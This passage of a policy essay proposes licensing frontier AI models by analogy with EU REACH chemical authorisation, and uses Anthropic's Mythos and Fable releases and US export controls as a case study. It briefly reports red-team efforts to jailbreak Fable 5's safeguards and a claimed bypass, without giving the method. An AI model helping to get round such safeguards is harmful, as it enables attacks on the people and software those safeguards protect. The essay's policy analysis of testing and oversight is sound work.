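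The permit also needs to define use. New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also excludes access given mainly for research. The illustration keeps an exemption for testing in a secure environment, because nobody could assess a model that the developer was not allowed to run.

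The illustration covers a developer's everyday internal use of its own model. A model that writes code inside the company could cause damage before any customer sees it, and the state laws already require large developers to send the authorities regular summaries of their assessments of this risk. This gives four kinds of use: internal work, access for selected organisations, a general service with safeguards, and publication of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Publication would be the hardest to justify, because the developer could not monitor or stop what people did with their copies.

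Within each kind, the applicant has to describe the task precisely. Writing only "defensive cybersecurity" would repeat the fault of the chromium trioxide permit, which required "hardness" without a number. A better description would be "finding and fixing flaws in software that the user maintains or has written permission to test". An inspector could check that against the written permission and the developer's records of what the user did.

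### What counts as a safer alternative

As under REACH, the analysis starts with the function. Suppose a bank wants to find and fix the flaws in its payment software before criminals do. It could use a weaker model, or a narrow tool that reports flaws and suggests repairs but refuses to write attacks. Claude Security, for example, scans code and suggests repairs using Anthropic's publicly available models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

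The developer could also run the dangerous model itself and give the bank the results. The bank would then get the service without handling the hazard, much as electronic receipts remove the need for BPA in till paper. But the bank would have to show the developer its code, which it might have good reasons not to do.

Restricted access is harder to classify, because giving the same model to fewer people is more like taking a protective measure than switching to a different substance. The illustration treats it as an alternative to general release. Otherwise, a developer could justify a general release by pointing to benefits that a few hundred selected organisations could have produced on their own.

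The assessor then has to decide how much loss of performance is acceptable. Suppose the strongest model finds 100 serious flaws in the bank's software and the weaker one finds 85, or 95 if the bank runs it for another week. Under the test in the Commission's 2022 refusal, the extra week would probably count as a reasonable effort. The five flaws that the weaker model still misses might justify using the stronger one if any of them would let an attacker empty customers' accounts, but not if they could only disrupt printing.

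A rival's equally dangerous model would not be a safer alternative, although its release might mean that a second release adds less risk. The state laws allow a limited version of this argument. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot rely on another company's chatbot giving the same dangerous answer. The illustration adopts this rule because otherwise each developer could use its competitors' releases to justify its own.

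The EU Code also involves comparing models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar safety depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. In the illustration, an assessor could instead use such a comparison to refuse a permit because a safer model did the job well enough.

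### Assessment, duration and systems already in use

Two expert panels would divide the work much as RAC and SEAC do. One would test the capability and the safeguards, and the other would examine the benefits and the alternatives, with evidence from companies that make safer tools. The government would make the final decision and publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

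Illinois's law has a useful rule for the evaluators. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But under that law the developer still chooses the auditor. In the illustration, the agency chooses the evaluators and developers pay for them through a levy like the one that will fund New York's new AI office.

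The benefits would be difficult to weigh against the harm, because nobody can say how many attacks a particular release would cause. The second panel could instead calculate a break-even point, as ECHA's committees did for pollutants they could not price. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it called the figure hard to estimate. If a release brought benefits worth $1 billion a year, the break-even point would be:

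1 billion / 500 billion = 0.2%

The release would be worthwhile only if it raised the cost of cybercrime by less than 0.2%. The panel would also have to consider rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, enough on its own to cancel the benefit.

REACH's usual review periods would be far too long for AI. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The permit in the illustration lasts six months, and the holder has to file a review report two months before it ends. Filing the report extends the permit by at most 60 days, so a slow authority cannot turn a short permit into a long one. The authority can also suspend the permit immediately if someone finds a serious way round the safeguards.

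Some models with a listed capability may already have millions of users. To avoid the open-ended delays of REACH's transitional arrangement, the illustration gives their developers three months to apply and lets them continue for at most six more months while the authority decides. During that time they must monitor for misuse and report it.

This works for models that customers reach over the internet, because the developer can switch them off. The developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the authority could only stop further distribution and require companies that offer the model as a service to apply for a permit.

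### The example of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it did not plan to release the model generally, and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more would join once they met its security requirements.

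A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a different model, Opus 4.8, answers certain questions about cybersecurity and biology instead of Fable 5. The selected defenders were to get Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's launch post described as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

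Anthropic did not need a permit by justification for any of this. The table shows what it would have had to prove to get one in this illustration.

| Form of access | What the applicant would have to show | Public evidence | What an assessor would also want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected defenders | They need its hacking ability to secure their software, no safer tool would do, and the benefits outweigh the risk | Model card; benchmark comparison with Opus 4.6; more than 10,000 serious flaws found | How many of these flaws a weaker model would miss, and how many the defenders have repaired |
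| Fable 5 for the public | The safeguards keep its hacking ability out of users' reach | Anthropic's summary of safeguard tests by governments and outside organisations | The full test results and a pass mark set in advance |
| Mythos 5 for selected defenders | They need more than Mythos Preview can do | Anthropic's statement that it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model | The additional flaws it finds in the defenders' own software |

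Mythos Preview has the strongest case for need. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic reported that some of the flaws the model found had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests, which is good evidence that the older methods were not enough. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 was not enough, because Opus 4.6 might have found some of the same flaws if someone had run it on the same code.

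The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. To estimate the benefit, an assessor would need to know how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. Finding more may therefore do little good at first, and a long list of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous if it leaked. A permit could require defenders to show they can repair what they find.

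Fable 5 would fall under the adequate control route if its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic said that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the blocked abilities. But Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, so it added monitoring and kept customer data for 30 days to help detect and stop attacks.

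Whether this counts as adequate control depends on the standard the authority sets. It could accept the safeguards if independent testers fail to break them within a fixed number of hours. It could also decide that no known safeguard is reliable enough, and treat hacking ability like a non-threshold substance. Anthropic would then have to show that the public had no suitable alternative to Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 was already available to them. It would have to name tasks that Opus 4.8 does not do well enough, because "general assistance" is as vague a use as "painting metal".

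An assessor would also have asked about Anthropic's statement, one week before the release, that releasing Mythos-level capabilities generally would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One possible explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards block much of its cybersecurity ability for all users, which is easier than helping defenders while refusing attackers. Many users did complain that the safeguards blocked too much.

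*Behold Mythos!* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the size, architecture, training data or training methods of the two June models. An assessor might not need these details, because the permit would depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

### How the US government intervened

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government used its existing export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to comply. It said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but it understood that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

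Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. In a permit application, this argument would have helped Anthropic by suggesting that the bypass added little risk, but it would also have suggested that defenders do not need Mythos to find simple flaws. The application would therefore have to justify Mythos by its use in finding harder ones.

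In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access to Fable 5 then returned worldwide, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

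For a few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. A permit by justification could produce the same result, because a defender of critical software can show a specific need and a member of the public usually can't.

But the order classified people by nationality rather than need, and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said companies should consider whether they need internal controls to check their users' nationality. Under the illustration, a foreign hospital that wanted to secure its own software could get access, while an American company with no particular need could not.

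Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access, depending on their work. This resembles the step in the illustration where each organisation explains its need, except that the company selling the model also decides who gets it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is also available to vetted life scientists. If the authority also listed dangerous biological capabilities, those capabilities would need a separate permit, and the safer alternatives would be different.

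## Whether a permit by justification would work for AI

The law scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have come closest to proposing a permit by justification for AI. In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), they suggested treating high-risk AI models as unlawful until the developer shows otherwise. Most other proposals for approval before release would require only that a model be safe enough, and critics doubt that even this would work.

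### Proposals for approval before release

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) proposed a licence based on this idea. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. This justification, or a summary of it, would be public, and the authority would periodically reassess the risks.

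They were thinking mainly of systems that classify people. In one of their examples, an authority might allow a facial recognition database of terrorists but not the use of facial recognition to ticket speeding drivers. This is close to an alternatives test, because a camera that reads number plates is enough to catch a speeding driver.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) discussed licensing for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would have to meet safety standards to get a licence to deploy such a model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. They would reserve licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers prove that certain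 risks stay below limits set by a regulator.

Supporters often compare such a scheme to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA considers benefits, since a company must show that its drug works, but the company usually doesn't have to show that no safer drug exists. In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell warned that simply copying the FDA would suit AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes a more agile scheme than earlier ones, with regulators involved at every stage of development to reduce surprises after approval.

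By December 2026, the US Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models. Senate negotiators had already discussed a power to block models in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

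### The case for putting the burden on developers

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's attempt to reopen the *Nuclear Tests* case. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party that threatens irreversible damage holds most of the information about it.

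This is only partly true of AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. A developer can show that its model writes working attacks on hospital software, but it may not know which criminal groups want to attack hospitals or how many hospitals have outdated systems. The authority would have to supply that evidence itself, whereas SEAC relied on the applicant's file and the consultation.

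The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. A developer could protect itself by running few tests if the authority had to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a missing test counts against a developer that has to prove its own case. The lead chromate file shows how much the burden of proof matters, since the Commission first granted and later refused a permit on much the same evidence.

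A permit of this kind could also create a market for safer designs. A company that sells a tool for finding software flaws, but not for exploiting them, would gain customers if the authority refused to license a more dangerous model for the same job. Under REACH, paint makers that had given up lead chromates were instead at a disadvantage for years, because they had to compete with companies still using the cheaper pigment. But the company selling the safer tool would profit from exaggerating how well it works, so the assessors should test it themselves.

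Because permits expire, the developer would have to justify the model's use again when better alternatives appeared, but by then users may depend on it. Malgieri and Pasquale described how distressed users of the companion chatbot Replika were after Italy's data protection authority blocked it in 2023. They took this as a reason to check systems before release, but people could be just as distressed when a permit ends. A developer could even count its users' dependence as a benefit of continued use. To prevent this, the permitting authority could require a plan for moving users to another product, much like a substitution plan under REACH.

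Finally, outsiders could challenge a permit if the authority had to publish its reasons. Sweden won its case largely because the Commission had written its doubts into the permit. An AI authority would have to keep more of its evidence secret than the Commission does, since a full account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. The law would therefore have to let judges see the secret evidence. It would also have to say who may sue, because environmental groups have found it hard to challenge REACH permits.

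### What critics of the US system object to

The United States already has something like a licensing system, but no law sets out its rules. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump stated that the order authorised no mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI". According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a permit requirement without statutory authority.

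But ten days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the government cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes these events and argues that the testing programme is voluntary "in name only".

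The AI policy writer Dean Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a model approved. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government had still not published its framework in October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The news site Axios described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

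Secrecy makes political abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may output.

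These are good objections to secret approval at an official's discretion, but weaker ones to a permit whose tests are set by law and whose reasons are public. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Even with public reasons, the government would keep some leverage, because a vague test such as "benefits outweigh risks" leaves officials room to favour a friendly company. REACH offers little evidence on this danger, because the Commission's decisions need the support of many governments and because chemicals, unlike AI models, are not used to answer questions about politicians.

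### When a new capability has no equivalent

One objection is that a developer might pass the alternatives test simply because its model can do something no other product can. DCC made a similar argument for its pigments, but the Court of Justice rejected a test under which any loss of performance disqualifies an alternative. This weakens the objection where people can already do the job some other way.

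The objection is stronger when a model does something nobody could do before. REACH mostly deals with existing uses, such as painting bridges, for which companies can usually name several possible substitutes. If a new model could design treatments for a disease that researchers have never been able to treat, there would be no substitute to compare it with, and the applicant would easily pass the test.

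One answer is to count waiting as an alternative. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $12 billion a year, and its developer could add reliable safeguards within six months. Refusing the permit until then would cost society about $6 billion, not all the model's future benefits. The developer would have to show why those benefits could not wait, which may be easy if they include a treatment for dying patients. REACH does not take this approach, because an alternative still in development does not count as available.

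### When speculative benefits outweigh the harm

Applicants have an incentive to claim large benefits. A developer might claim that a general release has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a medical discovery worth $1 trillion. The expected benefit would be $10 billion, which would outweigh the $5 billion expected cost of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster.

An assessor should ask how much of the benefit depends on general release. If giving only selected laboratories access would preserve nine-tenths of the chance of a discovery, general release would add only $1 billion in expected benefit. Assuming that restricted access carried little of the risk, the expected cost of the disaster would exceed that sum. The assessor should also apply the same standard of evidence to benefits and risks, so an authority that ignores a 1 in 100 chance of disaster as too speculative cannot count a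 1 in 100 chance of a cure.

The REACH record supports this objection. SEAC accepted only a fifth of the benefits applicants claimed for using carcinogens, although most applicants were established businesses and it could ask about their accounts. An AI developer's forecast of future discoveries would be much harder to check.

Using company revenue as a more cautious measure would not solve the problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators decided how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by using a ratio from aviation, where the regulators had estimated benefits from company revenue. For AI, a revenue measure would miss scientific advances that earn the developer little. Malgieri and Pasquale noted a bias in the other direction, since jobs and growth are often easier to quantify than the effects of discrimination or disinformation.

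### When nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe

RAC could estimate the cancer risk from chromium because researchers had studied exposed workers over many years. Koessler and colleagues wrote that there was little data on past AI incidents and that experts had a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. They concluded that estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for deciding a case.

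Testing helps less than one might expect. If testers make *n* random, independent attempts to break a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about:

3 / *n*

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failed attempts. Real attackers also don't choose their methods at random, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it.

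Even with good estimates, an authority would have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues report that the limits for accidents killing 1,000 people differ by a factor of up to 100,000 across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the Dutch nuclear limit on the annual probability is:

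10⁻⁵ / *N*²

The permitted probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but has to be 10,000 times less likely. A socio-economic analysis that multiplies deaths by a fixed price would require it to be only 100 times less likely.

An AI regulator could therefore refuse any permit above a set limit on catastrophic risk and weigh benefits only below it. Regulators cannot learn from REACH where to set that limit or whether they could enforce it. The harm from most authorised chemicals builds up through repeated exposure, which inspectors can measure and reduce, whereas a single misuse of an AI model might cause most of the harm at once.

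### When a release cannot be undone

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the permit's expiry nor a successful court challenge can bring the copies back. Lead paint also stays on a bridge after a refusal, but people can keep making new copies of the weights. Experience with REACH does not resolve this objection, because its reviews and suspensions depend on the authority being able to stop the use.

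Restricted access is not always safe either. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered licences for developing models, with security as one possible condition. They noted that US rules already require a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft.

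*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual way to introduce permits. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting. However, a justification written before training would have to describe a model that does not exist yet. The developer could explain its security and its plans for testing, but could hardly prove that no safer model would do the same job.

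If a permit allowed a developer to publish weights, the authority could at least delay its effect until the time limit for legal challenges had passed, which is two months in the EU. That delay would not have helped with the lead chromates, where Sweden sued in time but the General Court took more than two years to decide. A court would need the power to extend the delay while it heard the case. Anderljung and colleagues valued open models for research and public scrutiny, but thought it might be prudent to hold back dangerous capabilities until developers could show they could deploy them safely.

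### When the decision takes longer than a model generation

The lead chromate file took almost three years. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would have produced about eleven versions of Mythos in that time. The REACH record supports this objection more clearly than it supports any other.

In the lead chromates case, ECHA's committees adopted their opinions about thirteen months after the application, and the Commission took another twenty months to decide. An AI authority could avoid much of that second delay with a firm deadline and a rule that the developer must wait until it has a permit. Unlike a REACH applicant that filed on time and could keep selling, a developer that had to wait would lose sales every day. That would put pressure on the authority, which might approve a weak application to avoid blame for the delay.

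The US government cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days after its limited launch, so a quick decision is possible. But REACH allows eight weeks just for the public to suggest alternatives, and a procedure open to outsiders would probably never be as fast as private talks. Assessors could start during training, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests, and consult the public on the intended uses before the model is finished.

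The number of applications also matters. If five developers each released four models a year and applied for four kinds of use per model, they would file 80 applications a year, compared with about 46 under REACH, where a backlog built up. If every customer with a special need also applied, there might be thousands. The authority would then have to accept broader uses, and broad uses made the lead chromate and chromium trioxide permits hard to justify.

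### When development moves abroad

Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the US limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Companies might also move their development to a country without permits.

A permit requirement could apply to every model offered in a country, wherever the developer trained it. A company that moved abroad would still need a permit to sell to customers at home. REACH authorisation does not cover imported articles. An AI law could avoid this gap for models that companies provide over the internet, but it would be much harder to stop people from downloading weights published abroad.

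Relocation would also do less to protect the country that refused the permit than it does with chemicals. A plating shop that moves abroad takes its fumes with it, but a model developed and sold abroad could still help criminals attack hospitals at home. Koessler and colleagues note that a cyberattack can target any system, especially one connected to the internet. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, the country would lose the business and still face much of the risk.

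The REACH record gives this objection only limited support. One maker of a cancer treatment moved production out of the EU, but the Commission has refused too few applications to show how many applicants that threaten to relocate would actually leave.

### When the cost protects large companies

Kristian Stout warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) that even voluntary reviews could favour established companies. Anderljung and colleagues similarly worried that, under licensing, early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that a regulator without enough expertise would come to depend on the companies it supervised.

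The REACH record supports the concern about costs. A small plating shop might spend half a year's profit on its own application, while a large AI developer would hardly notice the same amount. Malgieri and Pasquale would apply the strictest rules to large companies first. But they acknowledged that a start-up can also build a dangerous system, so they preferred to give small companies lighter duties rather than a full exemption.

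Exempting small applicants completely would become more dangerous as models get cheaper to copy. In 2023 Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. According to Anderljung and colleagues, later research suggested that this method did not match the larger model, but the project still shows how little an attempt can cost. Subsidies would be safer than an exemption because the authority would still examine small applicants' models.

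### Three other designs

Under a **safety threshold**, a developer may release any model whose risk stays below a set level, whether or not anyone needs it. Wasil and colleagues propose this, and REACH's adequate control route works similarly. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set limits on capabilities, then relying mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable.

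**General limits** apply to every developer without individual approval. The REACH equivalent is the planned restriction on chromium(VI). The original FRONTIER Act combined independent audits with incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ball proposed having certified auditors check each developer against its own safety framework instead of licensing individual models, according to a summary by the AI education company SmarterX.

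A **ban with essential-use exemptions** forbids the capability except for uses that pass the essential use test.

| | Permit by justification | Safety threshold | General limits | Ban with essential-use exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability with no equivalent | Passes the alternatives test easily | Must still be safe enough | Must still meet the limits | Allowed only if the use is essential |
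| Speculative benefits | Can outweigh the harm | Cannot excuse a risk above the threshold | Cannot excuse a breach | Count only if the use is essential |
| Catastrophic risk that nobody can price | Very hard to weigh | Needs a good estimate or a capability test | Covered only if the rules anticipate it | Forbidden by default |
| Published weights | Authority can refuse before publication | Authority can refuse before publication | Auditors may find the problem too late | No exemption can confine the copies to essential uses |
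| Speed | Slowest for each model | Faster, with only one question to settle | Slow to write, quick to apply | Slow to define, with few applications afterwards |
| Reason to move abroad | Strong if the need is doubtful | Weaker if good safeguards exist | Usually weakest | Strongest |

The safety threshold avoids the two objections to the alternatives test and the benefit test. But it does not encourage the use of a safer model once a dangerous one has passed. Its effect also depends on what the authority compares a new model with. Suppose each release may add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a disaster, measured against the models already on the market. Twenty releases could then add two percentage points, even if each one passed. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. An authority could prevent risk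 from accumulating this way by setting a single limit for all models combined, but it would then have to decide which developers may use it. A test of need would be one way to decide.

General limits suit risks that many developers share and that inspectors can check, such as weak security against theft. They avoid a queue of applications, but they can take years to prepare, as the chromium(VI) restriction shows. They are less suited to a capability that the rules' writers did not anticipate. Auditing a developer against its own framework is quicker to set up. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But a developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit.

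A ban with exemptions is the strictest design and deals best with doubtful benefits, because profit from a frivolous use does not count towards an exemption. It suits a narrow capability that only a few laboratories could need for defensive research, such as designing a more dangerous virus. A general-purpose model is a poor fit because the same model may help one customer repair a hospital's software and another write advertisements. The authority would have to separate the dangerous capability from the rest of the model, and the ban would be only as effective as the safeguards separating them.

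An AI law could also combine these designs. Koessler and colleagues report that many industries use two risk thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI law could require a permit by justification only in this middle band. A developer whose model had adequate safeguards would not have to prove that anyone needs it, and no promised benefit could justify a model above the upper limit. Until risk estimates improve, the authority would have to define the bands mainly by what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up in tests.
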